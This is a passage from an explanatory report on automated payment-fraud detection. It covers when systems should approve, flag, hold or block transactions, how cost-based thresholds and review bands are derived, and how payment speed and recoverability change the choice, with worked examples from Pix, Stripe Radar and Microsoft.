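# Automated fraud detection with human oversight: when a system should act at once and when it should flag for review

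## What it means for a fraud system to act or to flag

Automated fraud detection uses software to pick out dishonest events from a stream of mostly honest ones, such as card payments, bank transfers, account logins or claims for public benefits. The software gives each event a fraud score, a number for how likely the event is to be fraudulent. The system can then act automatically, before any person has looked at the case, or it can bring a person in. It does the latter either by sending an alert while the event goes ahead (a flag) or by pausing the event until someone decides (a hold).

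Many organisations let a system act on some cases and flag others. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 55% of AI uses in the sector involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the software decided a range of cases and people handled the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. These figures cover every use of AI in finance, not just fraud detection. They are also ageing, and a newer survey is under way, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

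### One transfer, from event to outcome

Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank, makes a good example because Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, have built an open-source simulator of it and set out the rules and public data behind it. Suppose a customer opens her bank's app one afternoon and sends R$1,975 to someone she has never paid before. (That was the average size, in 2025, of a transfer for which banks accepted a fraud complaint.)

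Suppose a stranger phones a bank customer and persuades her to make a payment. Before the money moves, her bank gathers features, which are facts that a model can use. The features about her are the amount, the hour, the device, and her payments over the last 90 days. The bank gets the features about the receiver from a central directory. These are the type and age of the account, how many payments it has settled, and whether other institutions have marked it for fraud. The bank has no feature for the phone call.

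A model turns the features into a score, and the bank compares the score with one or more thresholds at which an event's treatment changes. In the simulator, a transfer with a low score goes through and settles permanently within seconds. The bank can block a transfer with a very high score. A score in between produces what Zeimarani and colleagues call an alert and this report calls a hold. The bank may delay the transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night while an analyst reviews it. If nobody has decided by then, the transfer settles.

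The bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent only later, if at all. The customer has 80 days to contest the payment, and until she does, the bank's records show an ordinary transfer. The time between an event and the evidence of whether it was fraudulent is called the label delay. If the bank had blocked the transfer, it might never have found out, because a refused payment leaves no outcome to observe. Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which outcomes are observed for only some events.

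Investigators supply some labels faster. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a card-fraud system that raises a small fixed number of alerts a day. The investigators' verdicts train one classifier, and the older, delayed labels train a second. But investigators are few, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, so they can check only a limited number of alerts. A bank's handling of today's transfers therefore determines which of its mistakes it can see next month.

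A fraud system can also check a payment twice. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) distinguishes a real-time check from a second check after the payment is complete. The real-time check has to be quick, and it misses much fraud in order to avoid blocking genuine payments. The second check can draw on the card's past transactions, and human investigators verify its alerts before they block the card.

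### The possible actions, in order of force

According to *Transaction risk prevention*, published by the payment processor Stripe, its fraud product Radar uses hundreds of risk factors to score a payment from 0 to 99. By default, Radar treats scores of 65 to 74 as elevated risk but allows the payment, and treats scores of 75 or above as high risk and blocks it.

| Action | What happens to the event | Example |
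|---|---|---|
| Approve | It goes ahead and nobody looks | Radar's treatment of normal-risk payments |
| Flag | It goes ahead and a person receives an alert | Radar's review queue for elevated-risk payments |
| Step-up check | It waits for the customer to give extra proof of identity or intent | 3D Secure, an added authentication step for card payments |
| Hold | It waits for a person or a further check | A suspicious Pix transfer, for up to 30 minutes by day |
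| Block | It does not happen | Radar's treatment of high-risk payments |
| Freeze | Activity on the whole account stops | A Brazilian institution's duty to reject the Pix payments of a user it has marked for fraud |

Everyday names don't reliably show what a fraud system does to a payment. Stripe's *Review payments* explains that payments in its review queue have typically gone through already, although "review" suggests a pause. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and mark it as fraudulent. This kind of review is a flag, and it does little for a merchant who ships the goods within an hour. If the merchant authorises the card first and collects the money later, the same queue can work as a hold.

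Step-up checks are often a compromise with few drawbacks, but Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* warns that using 3D Secure indiscriminately might lower the share of customers who complete a purchase. Identity checks are also weak against scams in which the genuine customer has been persuaded to pay, because she will pass the check.

These actions are only roughly ordered by force. Holding a rent payment due that day can do more harm than blocking a purchase that the customer can retry with another card. Approval also belongs on the list because it is an automatic action, and on Pix it is the one that the paying bank cannot reverse.

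### Likelihood, action and authority

Deciding whether to block a payment involves three separate questions: how likely fraud is, what to do about it, and who has the authority to do it. People often merge them when they speak of "the model's decision" to block a payment.

*ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes a system in which a machine-learning model produces a score, typically the probability of fraud given the features, and a separate set of rules then accepts the transaction, raises an alert or declines it. The rules can use the score and other facts, such as the amount. Several rules may fire at once with contradictory actions, so the system needs an order of priority among them. A R$20 purchase and a R$20,000 transfer can have the same 20% chance of fraud and still deserve different treatment, for cost reasons that the next section explains. *Deep Q-Network-based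 Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a similar division in retail banking. After scoring, the system applies rules about the business impact of a decision and rules about the wider fraud risk. Specialists then investigate alerts and may contact the account owner.

It is harder to say who has authority over a blocked payment. Stripe supplies the model, but it holds the business "ultimately responsible" for the payments it accepts. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that the business can change its blocking preferences. Only the account owner, administrators and developers can write their own rules. A person therefore exercised authority over the blocked payment, but did so in advance and for a whole class of payments, and nobody judged that particular payment.

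### Approving each action and supervising the system

The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from research on aircraft and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It refined a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank had devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes.

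Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reproduces the ten levels and notes that they mainly concern who has the authority to make the final decision. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. The levels in the middle matter most for fraud:

- At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves.
- At level 6 the human has a restricted time to veto the suggestion, after which the computer carries it out.
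- At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human.

The levels differ in what happens when the analyst does not respond. Suppose she goes home with forty proposed blocks on her screen. At level 5 none of them takes effect. At level 6 all of them do once the time runs out, and at level 7 they already have. Requiring approval for each action therefore limits the number of actions to what a person can review. Supervision sets no such limit, and the supervisor's control depends on what she can undo. On Radar, she may be able to undo less than it seems. A merchant who knows that a blocked payment was genuine can add it to an allow list, which prevents future blocks on that customer's card or email address, but Stripe does not retry the lost payment.

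One system can sit at several levels at once. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels separately to the different stages of a task, from taking in information to acting on it. On a held Pix transfer, the gathering of features and the scoring involve no human. The temporary stop is at level 7, since it happens first and the analyst hears of it afterwards. The final refusal is close to level 5, since the transfer settles if she does not respond. A bank that advertises a "human in the loop" would be right about the refusal and wrong about the delay. (*Beyond Levels of Automation* treats "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as degrees of human involvement; the supervisor is usually the one "on" it.)

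Neither arrangement guarantees that the human contributes anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a five-level scale for software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. At the fourth level the user is an approver, and the paper raises the question of how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". At the fifth the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. A fraud supervisor who can release a payment or unfreeze an account has more control than that. Watching is also hard, since people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes, according to vigilance research cited by Cummings.

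Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with critics that models like this scale may not describe what operators do in complex systems. It is safest to use the levels to state who decides, and to look elsewhere for evidence of how good the decisions are.

### Why most alerts are wrong

A false positive is a legitimate event that the system treats as fraud. A false positive that leads the system to refuse a payment is also called a false decline. A false negative is a fraudulent event that the system treats as legitimate. Precision is the share of flagged or blocked events that are fraudulent. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are fraudulent.

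Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of fraud that the detector catches, and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate events that it wrongly picks out. Then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In 2025, banks accepted fraud complaints on 0.0056% of Pix transfers, or 56 in a million. Among a million transfers, a detector that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly picks out 0.1% of legitimate transfers would catch about 50 of the 56 frauds and raise about 1,000 false alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are actual fraud, would be about 5%.

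The 0.0056% is not the true prevalence of fraud because, as Zeimarani and colleagues stress, it leaves out fraud that victims never report or that never reaches the complaints mechanism. Customers contested a larger share of transfers, 0.030%, and the table shows the results if all the contested transfers count as fraud.

| Frauds per million transfers | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
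|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 56 | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 34% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 270 | 1,000 | 21% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 270 | 100 | 73% |

At the lower base rate, cutting false positives tenfold raises precision from 5% to about a third. For half of the alerts to be correct at that rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 legitimate transfers. The same arithmetic applies to alarms for computer intrusions.

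Rarity also makes a detector harder to build. When Zeimarani and colleagues trained theirs at the 0.0056% rate, they had to switch off a standard software setting that ends training early, because it stopped six of ten runs before the model had learned to recognize victims' transfers.

Calibration is separate from ranking. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the events it scores at 20% turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank events in the right order without being calibrated, for instance if only 5% of the events it scores at 50% are fraudulent. That would not matter to a bank that reviews its hundred highest scores each day, but it matters a great deal to one that blocks events whenever fraud is more likely than not. Some scores are not meant as probabilities. Stripe presents Radar's score as an indicator of risk level, so a 75 should not be read as a 75% chance of fraud.

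### The case for each

The argument for acting at once rests on speed and volume. In a case from the Brazilian central bank's training material, the holders of the first accounts to receive stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that an analyst typically needs six minutes for a review, not counting time in a queue, so a review of such a transfer would typically end after the money had left. Pix also carries 5.94 billion transfers a month, and checking each one for six minutes would occupy about 3.7 million full-time reviewers. Almost every transfer must therefore get an automatic decision, and allowing a system only to approve transfers by itself is also a decision about who bears the losses.

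The argument for flagging or holding starts from precision. If the detector in the first row of the table blocked everything it picked out, it would stop 50 frauds and refuse 1,000 honest payments, some of them urgent. An analyst can find out what the detector's features leave out, sometimes with one phone call. In the simulator, analysts refuse about 61% of the frauds they review, averaged over the assumed mix of fraud types, and wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate transfers. If they reached all 1,050 cases in time, they would stop about 31 frauds and refuse 30 honest payments. Compared with blocking everything, that is 970 fewer wrongful refusals but 19 more frauds let through. This result is only an illustration, because the accuracy figures are assumptions without a public source.

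Both arguments can be right about the same bank. The 5% precision is an average over all alerts, and if the score ranks fraud well, precision is much higher among the top scores than among those just over the threshold. A bank can block the transactions with the top scores and send those just over the threshold to its analysts, which is roughly what Radar's two default thresholds do.

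## How the costs of errors set the thresholds

An organisation can set its thresholds by calculating the average cost of each action, given the probability *p* that an event is fraudulent, and choosing the action with the lowest cost. If the only actions are approving and blocking, the calculation needs two costs: *L*, the loss if a fraudulent event goes through, and *F*, the cost of blocking a legitimate customer.

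### One threshold: approve or block

Approving costs *pL* on average, because the loss arises only if the event is fraudulent. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*F*, because it does harm only if the customer is honest. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pL*, which rearranges to

block if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

A hypothetical bank loses $500 if it approves a fraudulent payment and $40 if it blocks an honest one, so its threshold is 40/540, or 7.4%. At a 10% chance of fraud, approving costs $50 on average and blocking costs $36, so the bank should block even though nine in ten such payments are honest. Elkan (2001) makes the same point about large card transactions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. His rule allows a cost for each of the four outcomes (fraud or not, blocked or not), and the formula above is the case where correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio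 of *F* to *L* matters, since multiplying both by the same number does not change the threshold.

Costs are easy to count twice. Elkan criticises the cost table in a well-known German loan dataset, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two entries should be equal. The table mixes forgone profits with actual losses. A merchant makes the same mistake if it includes the lost profit in *F* and also credits itself with that profit when it approves the sale.

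The rule also needs calibrated scores, which a common way of training models doesn't produce. Because frauds are rare, developers often train a model on a sample with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a model's scores to probabilities at the true base rate. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a score of 95% from a model trained on a balanced sample corresponds to a true probability of about 1.9%. A bank that compared the raw score with its 7.4% threshold would block a payment it should let through.

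### Two thresholds: adding review

Research on pattern recognition has long assigned a separate cost to handing a case over. Chow (1957), writing about machines that read printed characters, gave different weights to errors, rejections and correct recognition. "Rejection" here means that the machine declines to decide, not that anyone refuses a payment. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow's 1970 paper introduced the cost-based model that later work uses, in which the machine should abstain when the expected cost of deciding exceeds the cost of abstaining.

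Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention. Fraud review is more complicated because reviewers make mistakes, and their mistakes cost more on some cases than on others. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *s* the share of frauds that the reviewer stops, and *f* now the share of legitimate events that she wrongly refuses. If the payment waits for her decision, the three actions have these average costs:

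- approving costs *pL*
- holding and reviewing costs *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fF*
- blocking costs (1 − *p*)*F*

The middle line adds the price of the review to the frauds that she misses and the honest customers whom she refuses. To find where review becomes cheaper than approval, set the middle line below *pL* and collect the terms in *p*:

review beats approval if *p* > (*r* + *fF*) / (*sL* + *fF*)

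Comparing review with blocking in the same way gives the upper threshold:

review beats blocking if *p* < ((1 − *f*)*F* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*)*F* + (1 − *s*)*L*)

Suppose a review costs the bank $4, and reviewers stop 80% of frauds and wrongly refuse 5% of honest payments. Then the lower threshold is 6/402, or 1.5%, and the upper one is 34/138, or 24.6%. The old threshold of 7.4% lies between them, so it no longer has any effect.

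| Chance of fraud | Approve | Hold and review | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | $6.98 | $39.60 | Approve |
| 5% | $25.00 | $10.90 | $38.00 | Review |
| 10% | $50.00 | $15.80 | $36.00 | Review |
| 30% | $150.00 | $35.40 | $28.00 | Block |

The upper threshold depends mostly on how many frauds the reviewer misses. A reviewer who never erred would be worth using on any payment with a chance of fraud between 0.8% and 90%. At 30%, the real reviewer is too risky because she misses one fraud in five, and each costs $500. If she stopped only 61% of frauds and wrongly refused 3% of honest payments, as Zeimarani and colleagues assume for their simulated analysts, review would be worthwhile only between 1.7% and 14.9%. Few organisations know these rates for their own staff, and measured rates vary a good deal. The formula also assumes that the payment is held during review. If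 it has already gone through, *s* can include only the frauds that the reviewer can still undo.

Sometimes there is no review band at all. Review is most useful exactly at the single threshold, where approving and blocking cost the same and the system has least reason to prefer either. It pays there only if

(*s* − *f*) × *FL* / (*F* + *L*) > *r*

In the example, this fails when *L* is below about $6, or for any *L* if *F* is below about $5.33. When wrongly refusing someone costs almost nothing, a bank saves money by blocking doubtful payments instead of paying people to review them.

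### The amount at stake

The same model and the same reviewers need different thresholds for different payments. The table keeps every figure from the example except the loss.

| Loss if fraud passes | Single threshold | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 88.9% | None |
| $50 | 44.4% | 14.3% to 70.8% |
| $500 | 7.4% | 1.5% to 24.6% |
| $5,000 | 0.8% | 0.15% to 3.3% |

A payment with a 10% chance of fraud should go straight through if the loss would be $50, wait for a reviewer if it would be $500, and stop if it would be $5,000. A score cut-off that ignores the amount will get at least one of these wrong.

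Researchers call costs that vary from case to case example-dependent. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015), in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, point out that a missed card fraud may cost anything from a few euros to thousands. They trained decision trees to reduce total cost instead of the number of mistakes, and tested them on five data sets, including one of card fraud. They measured savings, the reduction in cost compared with treating every case as fraud or treating none as fraud, whichever cost less. The trees beat earlier cost-sensitive methods on three data sets and roughly matched them on the other two. Elkan recommends the simpler approach of training an ordinary model on the unaltered data and using the costs only when choosing the action.

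*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a threshold for each transfer. It assumes that investigating a transfer and contacting the cardholder costs a fixed sum *c*, whether or not the transfer is fraudulent, and that missing a fraud costs the transfer amount *A*. The threshold is then *c*/*A*. If *c* is €10, the threshold for a €1,000 transfer is a 1% chance of fraud. The paper's example uses this threshold to block transfers, but the formula suits an alert that leads to a quick check much better, because the only harm it counts from a false alarm is the cost of the phone call. The paper does allow for replacing the fixed cost with one that reflects customer friction.

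*L* can differ from the payment's amount, and *F*, the cost of blocking, can vary. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that systems that weigh only the transaction's value may miss the early frauds on a stolen card. Thieves can test a card with a small purchase before making a large one. Suppose a $5 fraud leads to a $500 fraud half of the time. Its *L* is then $255, and the review band runs from 2.9% to 38.2%. If *L* were only $5, the payment would never merit a review.

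Blocking a large payment may do more harm than blocking a small one, so *F* may rise with the amount. If *F* were always 8% of *L*, the threshold would stay at 7.4% for every amount. Elkan's card-payment example combines a fixed cost with a proportional one. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance plus the 2% of the payment that the bank would have earned, while refusing a fraudster brings a $20 benefit because it may prevent further fraud or lead to an arrest. The threshold is then about 23% for a $50 payment, 5.5% for $500 and 2.3% for $5,000, and it never falls below about 2%. The last row of the table, which assumes a $40 cost for blocking a $5,000 payment, probably understates that cost.

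### Microsoft's three actions, 2016 to 2018

Microsoft built a system of this kind for its online stores. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (Nanduri et al., 2020) describes how the company's system chose between approving, reviewing and rejecting each purchase. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) calls Microsoft's system the closest precedent for one with those three actions. The example is now old, but few companies have published their formulas.

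Microsoft counted profits instead of costs and gave rejection a profit of zero. Approving a purchase earns the margin *m* if the buyer is honest and loses the cost of the goods *c* if the buyer is a fraudster, provided the bank authorises the payment. The profit from reviewing a purchase is calculated from the same gain and loss, but it also accounts for the reviewer's decisions and subtracts the cost of the review. The system uses the risk score to estimate the probability of each outcome, then picks the action with the highest expected profit.

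Ignoring the banks, approving an order is better than rejecting it when *p* is below *m*/(*m* + *c*). This is the same single threshold, with the margin as *F* and the cost of goods as *L*. A seller should refuse an order for a device that sells for $100 and costs $80 if the chance of fraud is above 20%. For software that sells for $100 and costs $10 to supply, the threshold is 90%, so a seller of digital goods who considered only the margin and the cost of goods would accept a great deal of fraud.

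*L* should include the honest sales that a merchant may lose later for each fraud it lets through, because banks may authorise fewer of its payments when more of them turn out to be fraudulent. In Microsoft's data, a rise of one percentage point in the rate of chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them) went with a fall of about 15 percentage points in the authorisation rate. The paper says that the rise in chargebacks causes the fall in authorisations. The evidence is a correlation of −0.98 in one company's figures, so the size of the effect is less certain than it looks, but some reaction by the banks is plausible.

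Reviews cost Microsoft between $3 and $20 each and delayed the customer by two to six hours. To avoid wasting them, the system asked the bank to authorise a purchase before any reviewer saw it. Xbox purchases had no manual review. Over the two years, the number of reviews fell from 0.55 million to 0.24 million while sales grew, a cut of 56%, though the paper gives 70%. Nanduri and colleagues also report $75 million in savings from lower fraud losses, and a fall of 1.38 percentage points in the value of purchases wrongly rejected. The company reported these results itself, and they compare part of its business before and after a change, with no comparison group. They show that the approach can run at scale, but not how much of the improvement came from the choice of thresholds, because Microsoft also improved its models at the same time.

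### What it costs to refuse an honest customer

Microsoft's equation for a single purchase counts only the lost margin as the cost of a wrongful rejection. A fuller estimate has at least four parts: the lost sale, the support call, the chance that the customer leaves for good, and the harm to a customer who cannot access their money. Suppose half of a merchant's wrongly refused buyers give up on an order that would have earned it $6, for an average loss of $3. Support calls add $5. If 32% of refused customers never return, and each would have brought in another $100 of profit, departures add $32. These three parts total $40, the figure in the running example, and four-fifths of that total depends on the estimate of departures.

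The 32% is the share of declined cardholders who stopped shopping with the merchant, according to Javelin Strategy & Research's *Overcoming False Positives*, a white paper sponsored by the fraud-prevention company Riskified. Some of them might have stopped anyway, so declines may drive away fewer than 32%. If the true figure were 16%, *F* would be $24 and the upper threshold would fall from 24.6% to 15.3%.

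The same paper is the source of a much-quoted figure of $118 billion a year in declined payments in the United States. That is the value of the payments, not the loss from declining them. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* explains that the loss is hard to measure, partly because many people try other cards until one works. ClearSale's *The Lifetime Impact of Ecommerce False Declines, Generation by Generation*, from another seller of fraud protection, puts the worldwide cost at $443 billion a year. The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* (2026) carries a press release from the payment company BPC that cites a forecast of $297 billion by 2029. The three totals cover different places and years, and a bank can't learn from any of them what one wrongful block costs.

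Estimates of the card issuer's loss are much smaller. In the same release, BPC estimated from its modelling that the average issuer loses $160,000 a year in interchange, the fee an issuer earns on each purchase. PYMNTS's *Banks Find Debit's Real Cost in False Declines and Manual Fixes* uses the US Federal Reserve's average fee of 24 cents per regulated transaction to calculate that losing 50,000 debit transactions a month would cost an issuer $12,000 a month. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), an academic paper that used data from the Spanish bank BBVA, assumes that half of wrongly declined payments are lost to the card and that each would have earned a fee of 1.75%. *F* is then about 0.9% of the amount, or about $4.40 on a $500 payment.

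With *F* at $4.40, the bank in the example should block every $500 payment with more than a 0.9% chance of fraud and hire no reviewers, since *F* is below the $5.33 at which review can start to pay for itself. But an issuer that counts only its own fees leaves out the merchant's lost sale and the trouble caused to the cardholder, and may also leave out the future business it could lose from that cardholder. Microsoft's paper mentions shoppers who switch to another card after several rejections.

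The costs also differ between customers. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* that the top-spending 20% of accounts made up roughly 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments. That is only slightly more than their 70% share of all spending, but it suggests that one average *F* will be too low for a bank's most profitable customers. It may also be too low for its poorest ones. If a wrongful block leaves a household unable to pay the rent, that harm earns the bank no fee and appears in none of the industry totals. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, but someone still has to put a number on this harm before it can affect a threshold.

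Central-bank research is more helpful for estimating *L*. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016) found in *Chargebacks*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, that merchants end up liable for 70% to 80% of chargebacks and that fraud is the reason for about half of all chargebacks. Two firms handling the same payment may therefore face quite different losses. A bank's *L* also depends on whether the law makes it reimburse the victim and whether the victim remains a customer. According to Mendoza College of Business, Vamsi Kanuri studied 422,953 customers of a large US bank and found that victims tend to close their accounts if the bank cannot tell them who was responsible.

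Missed fraud leads to disputes and refunds, so researchers can count it. Wrongful blocks are harder to count because of selective labels, and a refused customer may take their business elsewhere gradually, over several years. *F* is therefore usually the least certain number in the calculation, and it makes sense to check how far the thresholds move when it changes. This table does so, again using the $500 loss.

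| Cost of a wrongful block | Single threshold | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3.8% | 1.2% to 12.6% |
| $40 | 7.4% | 1.5% to 24.6% |
| $80 | 13.8% | 2.0% to 40.9% |
| $400 | 44.4% | 5.7% to 78.3% |

Doubling *F* from $40 to $80 raises the threshold for blocking from 24.6% to 40.9%, but the threshold for review only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The review threshold moves little because reviewers refuse few honest customers. A bank that knows only that *F* lies between $20 and $80 can safely review everything between 2.0% and 12.6% and block everything above 40.9%. Between 12.6% and 40.9%, the right action depends on the exact value of *F*. If the bank has reviewers to spare, it has good reason to review these cases too, because a block that was too harsh is hard to detect.

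### Ceilings on false positives

Many organisations set a limit on errors instead of putting a cost on them. They might decide that the system may block no more than 0.1% of legitimate payments, and then catch as much fraud as they can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. An analyst takes past payments known to be legitimate, ranks them by score, and sets the threshold so that only one in a thousand scores above it.

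The limit still implies a view about costs. If the threshold is a 20% chance of fraud, the organisation is acting as though a wrongful block costs a quarter as much as a missed fraud. Calculating this ratio is useful because people who would hesitate to name a value for *F* can often tell when an implied one is absurd.

A ceiling on the false-positive rate also does little to limit the share of blocked customers who are legitimate. The Pix detector, for example, would have met the 0.1% limit even though 95% of its alerts were wrong. Deng instead sets one limit on the share of blocked events that are legitimate and another on the share of approved events that are fraudulent. He also reports the second share by value, because a few large frauds can make a low count misleading.

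Ceilings can also fail when a system contains several detectors, because each one adds false positives. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud controls for AI agents that make payments without a person confirming each one. Seven detectors, each fitted to a false-positive budget of 10%, together produced a review rate of 47%. If the detectors had erred independently, the rate would have been 52%, since the chance that none of them flags an honest event is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. To keep the total at 10%, seven independent detectors would each need a limit of about 1.5%.

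Srivastava and Paul solved this by combining the detectors' outputs into one score and setting the budget on that score. The system then flagged 6.5% of honest traffic, within the 10% limit. The 1% target for blocking was harder to meet. Three repetitions blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of honest sessions, because many honest sessions shared the highest score and no threshold could separate them.

A larger review budget did not always increase detection, either. The combined detectors caught 26% of attacks with a budget of 1%, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%. Choosing 10% because it is a round number would have allowed twice as many reviews as 5% without catching more attacks.

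Review cost matters more here than anywhere else in this section because the median payment was $0.007. A review, assumed to cost $1, costs 143 times that. Running the detectors on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the system would have cost more than the payments were worth. Srivastava and Paul conclude that it makes sense for a person to review an agent once enough evidence has built up, but not to review a single payment. They work for Gordon AI, the company behind the detectors. Their traffic was synthetic, with only about 30 attacks of most types, but neither this nor their affiliation affects the calculation of the 47%.

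### A fixed number of alerts

The other common limit is the number of cases staff can examine. If a team can handle 100 alerts a day, the system sends it 100, and the hundredth case sets the threshold. Analysts then review harmless payments on quiet days and miss serious cases during an attack.

In *Incorporating the cost of fraud*, the blogger dglassbrenner1 works through an example for a card issuer with 1,250 compromised cards in an hour. The model finds 65% of them, and 85% of the cards it flags are compromised. The system automatically declines a quarter of the flagged cards and sends the rest, about 717, to analysts. Each missed card costs $1,500, and each false alarm that an analyst reviews costs $75. These costs total about $664,000 an hour. The best number of analysts is two, because the second saves about $274,000 an hour compared with having one, and a third saves nothing because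 no cases are left.

That result assumes that each analyst reviews 500 cards an hour, or one every seven seconds. At six minutes a card, which Zeimarani and colleagues assume is typical for a Pix review, the same work would take 72 analysts. A calculation that leaves *F* out of one action is also biased towards that action. This formula leaves it out for honest customers whom the system declines automatically, so moving every case from the analysts to automatic decline would lower the calculated cost, whatever happened to the customers.

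When analysts are scarce, a review costs more than the analyst's wages because it takes time she could have spent on another case. Pricing each review in the running example at $10 instead of $4 narrows the review band to 3.0%–20.3%. The right price depends on the queue of cases waiting for review.

A team that can review only 100 cases a day should use those reviews where the expected saving is largest. Most alert systems send the cases with the highest scores. That is right if the system can't block payments, because the alternative to review is approval and the riskiest payments benefit most from review. If the system can block, many of the cases most worth reviewing will have lower scores than the payments it blocks by itself. For $500 payments, a review at a 20% chance of fraud saves $6.40 compared with blocking, while a review at 7.4% saves almost $24 compared with either automatic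 action.

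## Payment speed, reversibility and the options between blocking and flagging

The review thresholds in the running example assume that the payment is on hold until the reviewer decides. If the money has already gone, detecting the fraud saves only the amount that someone can still recover. On an instant payment system, that amount can fall to almost nothing within minutes.

### Cards and instant transfers

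A cardholder can usually dispute a card payment for weeks or months afterwards, and a merchant who gets a flag before shipping can often cancel the order. The flag is much less useful once the goods have shipped, because a chargeback refunds the cardholder without recovering the goods.

Because the paying bank cannot reverse a Pix transfer, the victim has to use the *Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (MED), or special return mechanism. Her bank reports the fraud, and the receiver's bank blocks any money left in the account and returns it if that bank agrees there was fraud. According to The Paypers' *Pix introduces digital dispute feature for fraud cases*, the two banks have up to seven days to assess a complaint made in the app, and a victim whose complaint is accepted gets her refund within eleven days.

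Usually little money is left to block. Zeimarani and colleagues report, using data from Brazil's central bank, that the MED returned 8.96% of the value of accepted complaints in 2025. For 52.3% of the value, the receiving account had no balance to return, and another 29.8% was still missing after a partial refund. According to the Banco Central do Brasil's training slides, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), this happened because banks could block only the first account to receive the money, while fraudsters quickly spread it across others.

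The training-material case mentioned earlier shows how quickly money can move. Five victims paid into the accounts of four money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Within two to four minutes, the mules forwarded it to a single hub account, which passed it to about twenty more. In under five hours, R$863,000 had moved through four hops. Banks need one to three minutes to notify each other of a fraud, so even a bank that spotted the first transfer immediately might have been too late.

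### Adding recovery to the cost model

Let *q* be the share of the money that is still recoverable when the reviewer reaches a decision. A flag costs *r* and saves *sqL* on average if the payment is fraudulent, so

flagging beats approval if *p* > *r* / (*sqL*)

A hold is the case where *q* is 1. With the earlier figures (a $4 review, a reviewer who recognises 80% of frauds, and a $500 loss), a hold saves more than it costs when the chance of fraud is above 1%. If only 9% of the money is recoverable, a flag does so when the chance is above 11.1%. Both thresholds ignore the honest customers whom reviewers wrongly refuse, which is why the 1% is lower than the 1.5% calculated before.

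In this example the bank shouldn't flag any payments, because blocking becomes cheaper than approving at 7.4%, while flagging becomes cheaper than approving only at 11.1%. More generally, blocking is cheaper than flagging when *p* exceeds (*F* − *r*) / (*F* + (1 − *sq*)*L*). The table combines the two conditions, with *F* at $40.

| Share still recoverable | Flagging beats approval above | Blocking beats flagging above | Range where flagging is cheapest |
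|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a hold) | 1.0% | 25.7% | 1.0% to 25.7% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 10.6% | 2.0% to 10.6% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 4.0% to 8.2% |
| 14.2% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% to 7.5% |
| 9% | 11.1% | 7.1% | None |

Flagging needs a recoverable share of at least 13.5% to be the cheapest action for any payment in this example.

This counts only the flagged payment, but many scams involve a series. Victims of romance scams make 10 payments on average before they or their bank realise what is happening, according to *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025). Suppose a flag on the first of ten $500 payments leads to a phone call that has a 10% chance of persuading the victim to stop. The expected saving then exceeds the cost of the flag when the chance of fraud is above 0.9%, even with *q* at 9%, because nearly all of the saving comes from the nine payments the victim hasn't made yet. A flag can also lead the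 bank to report the receiving account, which protects other people.

### How far to trust the 9%

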